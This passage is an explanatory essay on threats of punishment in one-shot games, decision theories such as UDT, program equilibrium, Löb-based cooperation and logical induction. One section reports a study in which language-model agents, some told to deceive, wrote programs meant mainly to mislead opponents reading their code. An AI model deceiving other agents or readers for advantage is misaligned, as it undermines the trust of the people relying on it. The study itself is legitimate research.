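# Uncertainty and error about an opponent's algorithm, and threats of punishment in one-shot games

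## What is the cheat-and-punish game, and why does prediction change it?

A threat of punishment is a warning that a particular act will bring harm to whoever does it, and carrying out the threat usually harms the punisher too. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and game theorists doubt such threats when the parties meet only once. Punishing cannot undo the damage, and there is no later meeting at which a reputation for toughness would help, so punishing only adds a second loss to the first. An offender who foresees this has little to fear.

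That reasoning assumes that nobody can look inside the punisher and see how it will decide. Some work in game theory and the theory of artificial agents drops this assumption and studies players that are computer programs and can read each other's source code. A threat between such players may deter cheating after all. But a punisher may then have to decide what to think and do when a program it believed it had understood cheats anyway, a problem that hardly arises in the ordinary theory.

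### The payoffs and the equilibria

Two players, A and B, meet once. A moves first and either cheats B or leaves B alone. If A leaves B alone, the game ends and both get 0. If A cheats, B sees it and then either punishes or relents. Relenting leaves A with 2 and B with −3, while punishing leaves A with −3 and B with −4. Punishing therefore lowers B's payoff by 1 and A's by 5, compared with relenting. The numbers are illustrative, and they already include everything the players care about, so B gets no extra satisfaction from revenge.

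A policy is a full rule that tells a player what to do for each thing it might observe. B's policy has to cover the case of cheating even if A never cheats. With two simple policies on each side, the game fits in a small table:

| | B never punishes | B punishes cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A does not cheat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A cheats | 2, −3 | −3, −4 |

The usual test for a stable outcome is Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry defines this as a set of strategies in which no player could get more by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs.

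Suppose B punishes cheating with probability x. If A cheats, it gets 2 when B doesn't punish and −3 when B does, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − x) − 3x = 2 − 5x. If A doesn't cheat, it gets 0, so A gains nothing from cheating when x is at least 2/5. When A doesn't cheat, B gets 0 whatever x is, so B can't gain by changing x. Therefore, every pair of strategies in which A never cheats and B punishes cheating with probability at least 2/5 is a Nash equilibrium.

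"Cheat, never punish" is also a Nash equilibrium. A gets 2 and would get 0 by holding back, while B gets −3 and would get −4 by punishing. There are no other equilibria, because if A cheats with any positive probability, B does strictly better by never punishing, and A's best response to that is to cheat every time.

Nash equilibrium thus allows two opposite outcomes because it is insensitive to what happens at points the players never reach. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, requires the policies to be best replies to each other from every point in the game, including those that play never reaches. We can find one by working back from the end of the tree. At the second fork, B gets −3 by relenting and −4 by punishing, so B relents. A foresees this and cheats, since cheating then gives A 2 instead of 0. "Cheat, never punish" is therefore the only subgame-perfect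 equilibrium, which rules out every deterrence equilibrium.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives a further reason to distrust deterrence equilibria, which is that they depend on a tie. B is indifferent between punishing and relenting only if B is certain that A will not cheat. If A cheats by mistake one time in a thousand, always punishing lowers B's average payoff by a thousandth of a unit compared with never punishing, which is enough to break the tie. The argument assumes that B's policy does not affect the chance of a mistake, which is reasonable as long as A cannot see the policy.

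### Threats that nobody would carry out

A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out after it failed to deter. B's threat fails this test, and so does a better-known one with the same structure. In Rasmusen's game Entry Deterrence I, a firm decides whether to enter a monopolist's market, and the monopolist then either shares the market or starts a price war. If the firm enters, sharing gives the entrant 40 and the monopolist 50, while a price war gives them −10 and 0. If the firm stays out, the monopolist keeps 300. The monopolist wants the entrant to expect a price war, but after entry he does better by sharing. Rasmusen concludes that the monopolist would use the threat only if he could bind himself to it, in which case he would never have to fight.

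Threatening A with greater harm would not make B's threat credible, because punishing would still lower B's own payoff by 1. Rasmusen makes this point with nuisance suits, hopeless lawsuits that a plaintiff files to get a settlement. If a trial would cost the plaintiff more than he can expect to win, he will drop the case before trial. The defendant foresees this and pays nothing, even if a trial would cost the defendant far more than it would cost the plaintiff. In the same way, A's payoff under punishment could fall from −3 to −3,000 and "cheat, never punish" would still be the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

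A player can get around this by changing the game. Rasmusen's plaintiff can pay his lawyer a nonrefundable fee in advance. He then loses that money whether or not he goes to trial, so any chance of winning is a reason to go on. B could do something similar by taking the loss of 1 from punishing before A moves. If A then cheated, B would get −4 whether it punished or relented, so the slightest preference for punishing would make it punish. If that deters A, B ends with −1, still much better than −3.

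Alternatively, B could move first and openly commit to punishing cheating with probability x. Any x above 2/5 deters A and gives B 0. If x is below 2/5, A cheats anyway and B gets −3 − x. Committing to punish three times in ten therefore gives B −3.3, which is worse than the −3 it would get with no threat. Rasmusen prefers to model commitment this way, as an explicit earlier move, rather than accept equilibria that are not subgame-perfect. The modeller can then specify which acts a player can commit to, and avoids needlessly many equilibria.

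Without such a device, B is inconsistent over time. Before the game, B prefers a policy of punishing, which brings 0 if A knows of it, to a policy of relenting, which brings −3. After A has cheated, B prefers relenting, which still brings −3, to punishing, which now brings −4. B's preferences over outcomes stay the same throughout. Its ranking of the policies changes only because B has learned that A cheated and now treats this as a fact it can no longer affect.

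### Players that can read each other's code

Now suppose A can read B's source code before moving. A can run B's program on the input "A has cheated" and see whether it outputs "punish" or "relent". Having the code doesn't guarantee that A can predict its output, but assume for now that A predicts B correctly. The order of moves hasn't changed, and B has made no promise and paid no deposit. But B's decision procedure now runs first in A's deliberation about whether to cheat, and again when B chooses whether to punish.

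If A cheats when it predicts that B will relent and otherwise leaves B alone, a policy of punishing earns B 0 and a policy of relenting earns it −3. This breaks the tie on which Rasmusen's objection rested, because B now does worse by being the sort of program that relents. Whether B can act on this when it has to choose depends on its decision theory, the standard by which it ranks its options. Three decision theories matter here.

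Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose own effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. B's punishment cannot change whether A cheated, so if B is a CDT agent, it relents at the second fork. If A can read B's code, A will foresee this and cheat. Philosophers disagree about the details of CDT. Wolfgang Schwarz holds that a choice should maximise expected utility at the time of choosing, and contrasts this with the "orthodox" version that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss, which uses the beliefs the agent had before it began to deliberate. The difference matters when an agent is still guessing what a predictor has done, but B has already seen what A did, so it relents under both versions.

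Timeless decision theory (TDT), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm is computed, including inside another agent's prediction. The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is good at reading people finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay on arrival. A CDT agent in his place would not pay once in town, so the driver leaves it in the desert. A TDT agent pays because it reasons that if it were the kind of agent that didn't pay, it would still be in the desert. But TDT still updates on its observations, taking them as given.

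Updateless decision theory (UDT) drops that last step. An agent using UDT chooses the policy that looked best before any observation, and follows it whatever it then observes. The theory's founding text, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), describes an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. For each possible Y, S considers how the programs it cares about, including the physical world, would run if it returned Y on input X. It then picks the Y with the highest expected utility. It never explicitly revises its probabilities in light of X. In general S cannot be sure what follows from its output, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities. He says that how to handle this kind of uncertainty is an open problem.

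Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with $100 and would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse has $100 either way. So UDT pays, even after it sees the coin land heads and paying can only lose money.

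The cheat-and-punish game fits the same form. The world-program first has A predict what B returns on the input "A has cheated". If A predicts "punish", the program ends and B gets 0. If A predicts "relent", A cheats, the program runs B on that input, B relents, and B gets −3. B therefore returns "punish". The original version of UDT picks an output for each input separately, while in later usage UDT chooses a whole policy at once. Both give the same result here because B has only one observation to prepare for. If A predicts correctly and responds to its prediction, B never receives the input and never takes the loss from punishing.

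### The exchange of September 2009

The puzzle about error came out of an argument about anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists and finds oneself in a particular situation. Yudkowsky's post "Outlawing Anthropics: An Updateless Dilemma", which appeared on the forum LessWrong in September 2009, describes an agent with 20 copies. A digit of pi unknown to the agent determines whether 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones, or the reverse. The copies in green rooms are then offered a deal. If they all accept, every copy in a green room gains $1 and every copy in a red room loses $3. Before the copies wake, the policy of accepting has an expected value of −$20. But a copy that wakes in a green room raises the probability of the mostly green case to 90 per cent, calculates an expected gain of $5.60, and wants to accept. Yudkowsky took this conflict as an argument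 that agents that update on such evidence would rewrite themselves to stop doing so.

A commenter whom the others addressed as Robin objected that game theory is full of ordinary choices that are inconsistent over time, and that until someone had resolved those, it was a great leap to blame anthropic updating for this one. One reply said that the criticism applied to Bayesian updating in general, and that UDT was the proposed replacement. UDT seemed to handle every case with a single agent, the reply said, but games between several agents remained open because there was no theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what calculation or proof would settle) to explain how one agent's computation bears on another's. Robin thought it odd to claim success everywhere except in the ordinary cases, which all involve several agents. Another reply insisted that TDT and UDT had already solved those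 too, so Robin proposed a simple one, the game of cheating and punishment. He gave no numbers, but the thread settled that A suffers a net loss if it cheats and B punishes.

Dai answered that the inconsistency comes from B updating on the fact that A has cheated. Suppose both players know, and know that the other knows, that A can simulate B or predict it accurately. Then B should reason that deciding to punish makes it more likely that A predicted punishment, and so less likely that A cheated. With the payoffs above, B is comparing 0 for punishing with −3 for not punishing, which favours punishing.

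He then noted that A could reason the same way and decide to cheat whatever it predicts, expecting B to foresee this and see that punishing is pointless. B would then be choosing between −3 and −4, and the result would again be "cheat, never punish". Dai said that UDT removes the inconsistency but turns a game with successive moves into one with simultaneous moves, which has more equilibria. Another participant pointed out that game theorists routinely make that conversion and use subgame perfection to discard the extra equilibria. Dai accepted the correction and restated the worry: under UDT, working backwards from the end of the tree no longer seems reasonable, and it is unclear what could replace it. This version seems right, because the Nash equilibria are unchanged but UDT removes the usual reason for rejecting most of them.

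The thread also contained a good defence of the classical view. A man might tap his baseball bat and talk about the people he has beaten up for crossing him. If such displays worked, a man with no intention of hitting anyone would do the same, so his listener learns nothing from it. If there are police reports of earlier beatings, the encounter is part of a repeated game and should be analysed as one. The argument applies to deterministic programs as much as to people, provided that the players see only each other's acts. It no longer holds when A can read the code that will actually make B's decision, because A can then tell a bluffing program from a punishing one.

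Other commenters asked what happens if A cheats anyway. One complained that the case was underspecified, since nobody had said how much A could see of B or which decision theory each was running. If B runs UDT and A predicts its response correctly, A should not cheat, so a B that finds itself cheated must have been wrong about A or about its own dispositions. This commenter at first thought a UDT agent would still punish, but then had doubts. B might be able to show that an A whose choice depended on B's response could not cheat. If A then cheated, B would be observing something it believed to be logically impossible, and it was unclear what its algorithm would do. TDT had a more obvious problem, because B might have no motive left to punish once it learned that its belief about A was false.

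One participant argued that B doesn't need to be certain what A will do. If A might cheat despite B's commitment to punish, and the odds still favour making the commitment, then having to punish occasionally is one of its expected downsides. The objection was that this was the convenient version of the problem, and that A's cheating might instead be possible only if B had mistaken A for a different program. The reply was that a decision algorithm should never be mistaken, only uncertain. On this view, B could still use what it had concluded about A by making its policy depend on that conclusion, while remaining able to reason about what it would do if the conclusion had been different.

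## What can an agent learn from its opponent's code, and what stays uncertain?

The claim that a decision algorithm should be uncertain but never mistaken doesn't specify what B could be uncertain about when A's code is visible. B may not know which program A is running, because the visible code may not be the code that makes A's choice. This is empirical uncertainty, and only observation can remove it. B may also know which program A is running but not what it will output. This is logical uncertainty, and B can reduce it by calculating, without observing anything new. B may also not know whether two programs compute the same thing, which is another logical question, but one that no general method can answer.

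*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows its program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and they haven't done the calculation. They can eventually resolve the second kind of uncertainty by thinking longer, but not the first.

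Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin toss, but not about a digit of pi that the reasoner hasn't yet calculated. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. In logic, any true statement about the digits of pi follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner that obeys this rule must be as sure of the correct digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

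Whether two programs compute the same thing matters especially if B uses TDT, which takes account of every place where B's algorithm is computed. If A predicts B with a shortened version of B's program, or a translation of it into another language, B has to know whether this still counts as computing B's algorithm.

### Comparing texts

Most work on programs that read each other uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

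In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium*, players submit programs instead of choosing acts directly. Each program can read the other's text and then chooses an act for its player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. The same method supports a wide range of payoffs in other games.

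This program doesn't have to analyse its opponent. It only checks whether the opponent's text matches its own, and if it does, the opponent will behave as it does. Its weakness is that it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard and McAfee each proposed this solution in the 1980s. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. An author can add a list of acceptable texts, but this helps only with programs the author has already thought of.

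The method also works in the cheat-and-punish game if one program contains instructions for both roles. As A, the program cheats unless B's text is identical to its own. As B, it punishes any cheating. If both authors submit this program, both players get 0. If A's author switches to a program that cheats, A gets −3. If B's author switches to any other program, A cheats and B gets at most −3. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, but a fragile one. If B's author merely renames a variable, A will cheat against a program that punishes, so A gets −3 and B gets −4.

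Reading code doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, "cheat, never punish", either. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every Nash equilibrium in which no one randomises remains a program equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore their opponents. Code-reading helps B only if A's program uses what it reads.

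### Running the opponent

A more flexible approach is to run the opponent's program, as A did earlier to find out how B would respond to cheating. This works whatever language B is written in, as long as B finishes. But suppose B runs A before answering, to check whether A would have cheated anyway. Then A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever gets an answer.

Programs that run each other can avoid an endless loop if each one sometimes acts without running its opponent. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of them meet, each new run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so if ε is 5 per cent, the chain averages 20 programs. The last program cooperates and all the others copy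 it, so both players always cooperate. A program that always defected would face cooperation only 5 per cent of the time, and its average payoff would be 1.1 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

With more than two players, this solution can fail. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is greater than one, so the simulations can multiply forever.

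In practice, it was once very hard to write a program that could make good use of an arbitrary opponent's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse opponents went so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the code and played at random.

### Proving facts about the opponent

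A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do, possibly without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

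The outcome is less clear when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Glass makes the same point about the rule "share if and only if they would share with me." When two players follow it, they could consistently both share or both refuse, and tracing the rule back any number of steps doesn't select one of these outcomes.

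Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, answers the question for FairBot. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of P, then P", it also proves P. A consistent system can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because it seems that a sensible system should accept the implication for every P.

Let P be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and Q the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then has five steps:

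1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves "if □P, then Q" and "if □Q, then P".
2. It follows that if P and Q both have proofs, then P and Q are both true.
3. Anyone with a proof of the combined statement "P and Q" can extract a proof of P and a proof of Q.
4. Putting these together, Peano arithmetic proves "if □(P and Q), then P and Q".
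5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so Peano arithmetic proves "P and Q".

Since the proof exists, both FairBots find it and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. This works even if the two programs have different texts or are written in different languages, which removes the main weakness of comparing texts.

The argument favours cooperation only because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate. Another program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same five steps, with the acts swapped, show that two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") and its FairBot-like counterpart DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation").

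Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources, which implies that two FairBots still cooperate if their limit on proof length is large enough. With a small limit, the result depends on what the program does when its search fails. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD facing a program that always defects. If CUPOD can consider only proofs of up to ten characters, it finds no proof that its opponent defects, so it cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

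FairBot also fails to maximise its payoff against a program that always cooperates, because it cooperates when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To make this check work, they let PrudentBot use the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The same axiom matters in the cheat-and-punish game.

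### Proof-based players in the cheat-and-punish game

Suppose that A leaves B alone if it finds a proof that B would punish cheating, and otherwise cheats. To begin with, suppose that there is no limit on the length of proofs and that both players use Peano arithmetic. The table below gives the outcome for four possible versions of B:

| B's rule if A has cheated | What A does | What B does, or would do | Payoffs |
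|---|---|---|---|
| Always punish | Leaves B alone | Would punish | 0, 0 |
| Always relent | Cheats | Relents | 2, −3 |
| Punish only if there is a proof that A leaves B alone | Leaves B alone | Would punish | 0, 0 |
| Punish unless there is a proof that A cheats | Cheats | Punishes | −3, −4 |

In the first two rows, B always does the same thing, so a short proof shows what it does. When B always relents, it is impossible to prove that B punishes, so A cheats.

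In the third row, B is the closest equivalent of FairBot. A doesn't cheat if it can prove that B would punish cheating, and B would punish cheating if it can prove that A doesn't cheat. These conditions are circular in the same way as before, so by Löb's theorem both statements have proofs and A doesn't cheat. B's rule is meant to punish only the kind of A that the threat deters, though it sounds odd that B would punish A for cheating because of a proof that A doesn't cheat.

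If A's author instead submits a program that always cheats, B finds no proof that A leaves it alone, so it relents and A gets 2. The third row is therefore not a program equilibrium. B's response to finding no proof benefits a program that cheats, whereas FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma responds by defecting, which hurts an opponent that gave it no reason to cooperate. The first row is a program equilibrium, because A's author can't get more than 0 against a B that always punishes, and B's author can never get more than 0.

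The fourth row reverses the burden of proof in the third, so B now punishes unless it can prove that A cheats. This leads to the worst outcome for both players, though it seems to repair the third row. B punishes exactly when there is no proof that A cheats, and A cheats exactly when there is no proof that B would punish. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove of any statement that it has no proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so such a proof would also prove that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so A cheats and B punishes.

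Both players lack the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which PrudentBot uses. Neither has misread the other's code or stopped searching too soon. If only A has the axiom, it can use the argument in the previous paragraph to prove that B's search will fail. A then knows that B would punish cheating, so it doesn't cheat, and both get 0. If only B has the axiom, it can prove that A will cheat, so it doesn't punish and gets −3, which is worse than the 0 it gets when only A has the axiom.

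In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rules in the fourth row are those of DUPOC and CUPOD. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what these two programs do against each other when both have a limit on proof length, and checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. Both programs are only a few lines long and anyone could read them, so the earlier uncertainty about the outcome was purely logical.

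### Observing a class of strategies

The approaches so far assume that a player could in principle see its opponent's whole strategy. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, argues that two players cannot both do this in a game that allows every logically possible strategy.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that a rational person should become a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against "straightforward maximisers", who always defect. Wärneryd asks why there should be only these two dispositions. There are four ways of responding to two dispositions, since one can cooperate with or defect against each. But each way of responding is itself a disposition, so there are then four dispositions and 16 ways of responding to them, and the number keeps growing without limit.

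To prove this, Wärneryd supposes that a complete set of strategies exists, each specifying what to do against every strategy in the set. He then defines a new strategy that, against any strategy s, does something different from what s does when it meets itself. The new strategy differs from each strategy s in how it acts against s, so it isn't in the set, and the set wasn't complete. The argument works whenever players have at least two possible acts.

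Computer programs avoid the contradiction because they can express only some of the logically possible strategies, but a related problem remains. One can easily write a program that runs its opponent against a copy of that opponent, then does the opposite of what the opponent did. If this program is given its own text, it runs itself on itself and never stops. Duclaux and colleagues therefore consider only sets of programs that always finish when they play each other.

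Wärneryd's own solution lets players observe only the class of the opponent's strategy. Suppose there are two classes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A strategy then specifies one act against each class, so there are only four. Suppose also that the strategy "cooperate with class 1, defect against class 2" is alone in class 1, and the other three are in class 2. If both players choose the strategy in class 1, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching.

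The class doesn't have to identify a single strategy. Wärneryd also puts both of the strategies that cooperate with class 1 into class 1, and the other two into class 2. A player can then no longer tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one, but mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium because the player only needs to know how the opponent would treat a cooperator. Similarly, in the cheat-and-punish game, A needs to know only whether B belongs to the class of programs that would punish it. If B's response depends only on whether A cheated, there is no circularity, since B isn't trying to observe A's strategy.

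Duclaux and colleagues extend this idea by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. A fixed rule generates these probabilities from the opponent's actual program. The rule can range from identifying that program with certainty to giving the same probabilities whatever the program is, which reduces the game to the ordinary one. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

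The information may still be false. Wärneryd warns that players who reported their own strategies would have reason to lie. He also doubts that evolution would produce reliable outward signs of a cooperative disposition in people, since a defector who carried the sign would do better than an honest cooperator. For programs, the equivalent problem is that the displayed code may not be the code that runs, and no analysis of the displayed code can settle whether it is.

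### Why logical uncertainty remains

Even when the code is genuine, an agent may not have time to work out what it will do. If B's program takes a week to return an answer and A has to choose within an hour, A must find a shortcut or guess. Self-reference makes this worse, because to predict B, A may have to work through B's own attempt to predict A.

Some questions about an opponent's code would stay open even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. It follows that none can decide whether two programs compute the same thing. For any program M, we can write a version of B that receives a number n, the amount A has taken, and runs M for n steps. It relents if M stops within those steps and punishes otherwise. This version always gives an answer, and it is equivalent to "always punish" if and only if M never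 stops. A general test for whether two programs are equivalent would therefore also solve Turing's problem.

In a one-shot game, lack of time is a more common obstacle than undecidability. A needs B's answer to only one input, and if A knows that B always gives an answer, A can get it by running B for long enough. Undecidability matters when A wants to know how B would behave in every possible case, when B might never answer, or when an agent needs to know whether another program is a version of its own.

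*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives some idea of how often a reader goes wrong when judging a program without running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the source code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs.

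The researchers also tested whether the models relied on familiar names. In one version they removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names, and in another they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 87.6 per cent of the original programs, 88.0 per cent of those with masked names and 84.2 per cent of the fully obfuscated ones. It was evidently following the logic of the code, but it still misjudged about one obfuscated program in six. Newer models would probably do better. The tested models did worse on programs that make random choices, where part of the uncertainty is empirical and reading the code can't remove it.

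In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The programs could also read each other's code while playing.

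The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage, and much less after that. But the agents kept adapting. From the second stage on, another language model, acting as judge, classed only 9.9 per cent of the new programs as independent of the opponent's earlier submissions. The agents, rather than their programs, now did most of the work of understanding the opponent, as they revised the programs between stages. A one-shot game doesn't allow such revision. The researchers had also told some agents to deceive when it was to their advantage. Only these agents often wrote programs intended mainly to mislead a reader, and they did not do much better than their opponents.

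### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent that can't finish a calculation still needs to assign probabilities to the possible answers. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for these probabilities, called the logical induction criterion. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives "B punishes" a probability of 70 per cent, it must buy and sell that share at 70 cents. The reasoner sets new prices each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

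Traders then look for mistakes in the prices. For example, if a statement and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the other. A reasoner meets the criterion if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. "Reasonably fast" means that the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion, and call any reasoner that meets it a logical inductor.

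A logical inductor's probabilities converge to a fully consistent limit, which is 1 for everything its axioms prove, 0 for everything they refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for everything else. The inductor also learns patterns long before it can check each case. Suppose a fast method generates an endless series of opponents that all punish cheating, each taking far longer to run than the last. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability that the nth opponent punishes, though it may not have time to run that opponent. This probability approaches 1 as n grows. If instead 30 per cent of the opponents punish and no fast method can pick out which, the probability approaches 30 per cent.

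A logical inductor can also handle statements about its own beliefs. Suppose that each day it assesses the statement "today the inductor gives this statement a probability below 80 per cent". High confidence would make the statement false and low confidence would make it true. Over time the inductor's probabilities approach 80 per cent, so closely that no fast trader can profit from guessing whether they will be above or below it. This is promising for players who have to predict each other's predictions.

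All these guarantees concern the long run, but the cheat-and-punish game happens once. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, it would still meet the criterion if every probability were set to 0 on day 23. No general calculation can establish by which day its beliefs will have become accurate, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues still suggest that logical inductors could already replace the all-knowing reasoners in formal models such as those of game theory.

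A logical inductor may therefore be, in the paper's phrase, "100% certain" of something that doesn't follow from its axioms, and correct itself only later. If B has to judge A's program before that correction, B may rule out the action A is about to take, even though B meets the logical induction criterion.

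## Can an agent be mistaken about its opponent's algorithm, or only uncertain?

B is uncertain whether A will cheat if it gives each possibility some probability. It is mistaken if it is certain of the wrong answer, as when it has ruled out cheating and A then cheats. Surprise alone doesn't show that B was mistaken. If B put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent and A cheated, B may have judged the evidence well and been unlucky.

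The difference matters because of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. An agent that follows it starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A hypothesis with a prior of one in a million can become probable if the evidence favours it strongly enough, but one with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. If B sees something that had probability 0 under all of its hypotheses, every product is 0 and the rule gives no answer.

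### The argument and its premises

The participant in the 2009 exchange who wrote that a decision algorithm should never be mistaken, only uncertain, gave no detailed argument. One can reconstruct it from three premises:

1. An agent can represent any gap in its knowledge as uncertainty, by spreading probability over the possibilities.
2. It becomes certain only of what it has proved.
3. Its proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

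If all three hold, the agent is never certain of anything false.

The claim makes more sense as advice to designers, as the word "should" suggests, than as a description of agents. As a description it is false, since a programmer can easily write an agent that assigns probability 0 to its opponent's actual algorithm. As advice, it isn't refuted by an example of a mistaken agent. Statisticians give similar advice, called Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. But the advice is useful only if an agent can follow it, so each premise has to be something an agent could achieve.

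### Two hypotheses and a third program

Suppose B has records of 20 trial games in which A could have cheated known punishers for a small gain. B thinks A is running one of two programs, Deterred or Heedless, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Deterred never cheats a punisher, while Heedless cheats at random half the time, whoever its opponent is. In fact, A runs a third program, which doesn't cheat punishers when the gain is small but always cheats when the gain is 2 or more.

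The records contain no cheating. Deterred would produce such a record every time, and Heedless about one time in a million. B therefore becomes 99.9999 per cent sure that A is running Deterred, and puts the chance of cheating in the real game at about one in two million. Then A cheats. Deterred never cheats against a punisher, so B rules it out and becomes 100 per cent sure that A is running Heedless. Both conclusions are false, even though B followed Bayes' rule correctly throughout.

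Now suppose B had kept 1 per cent for "none of these" and divided the rest equally between the two programs. To use Bayes' rule, B has to decide how likely the evidence would be if neither program were the right one. Suppose that, in this case, B treats every rate of cheating in the trials as equally likely, which gives 20 clean trials a probability of 1/21. Suppose also that it treats the real game as a new situation with an even chance of cheating. The two versions of B then compare as follows:

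| B's hypothesis about A | Before the trials | After 20 clean trials | After A cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without "none of these"* | | | |
| Deterred | 50% | 99.9999% | 0% |
| Heedless | 50% | 0.0001% | 100% |
| *With "none of these"* | | | |
| Deterred | 49.5% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Heedless | 49.5% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| None of these | 1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Before the real game, the two versions barely differ, since even the more cautious one puts the chance of cheating at about one in 2,000. After A cheats, the cautious version correctly concludes that A is probably running an algorithm it hadn't considered.

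This result depends on what B assumed about "none of these", which isn't a program that B can run or analyse, so B has to make up predictions for it. If B had treated each trial as a coin toss under "none of these", as it did under Heedless, the clean record would have counted equally against both. "None of these" would then have had a probability of only 2 per cent after the cheating.

### Putting every program on the list

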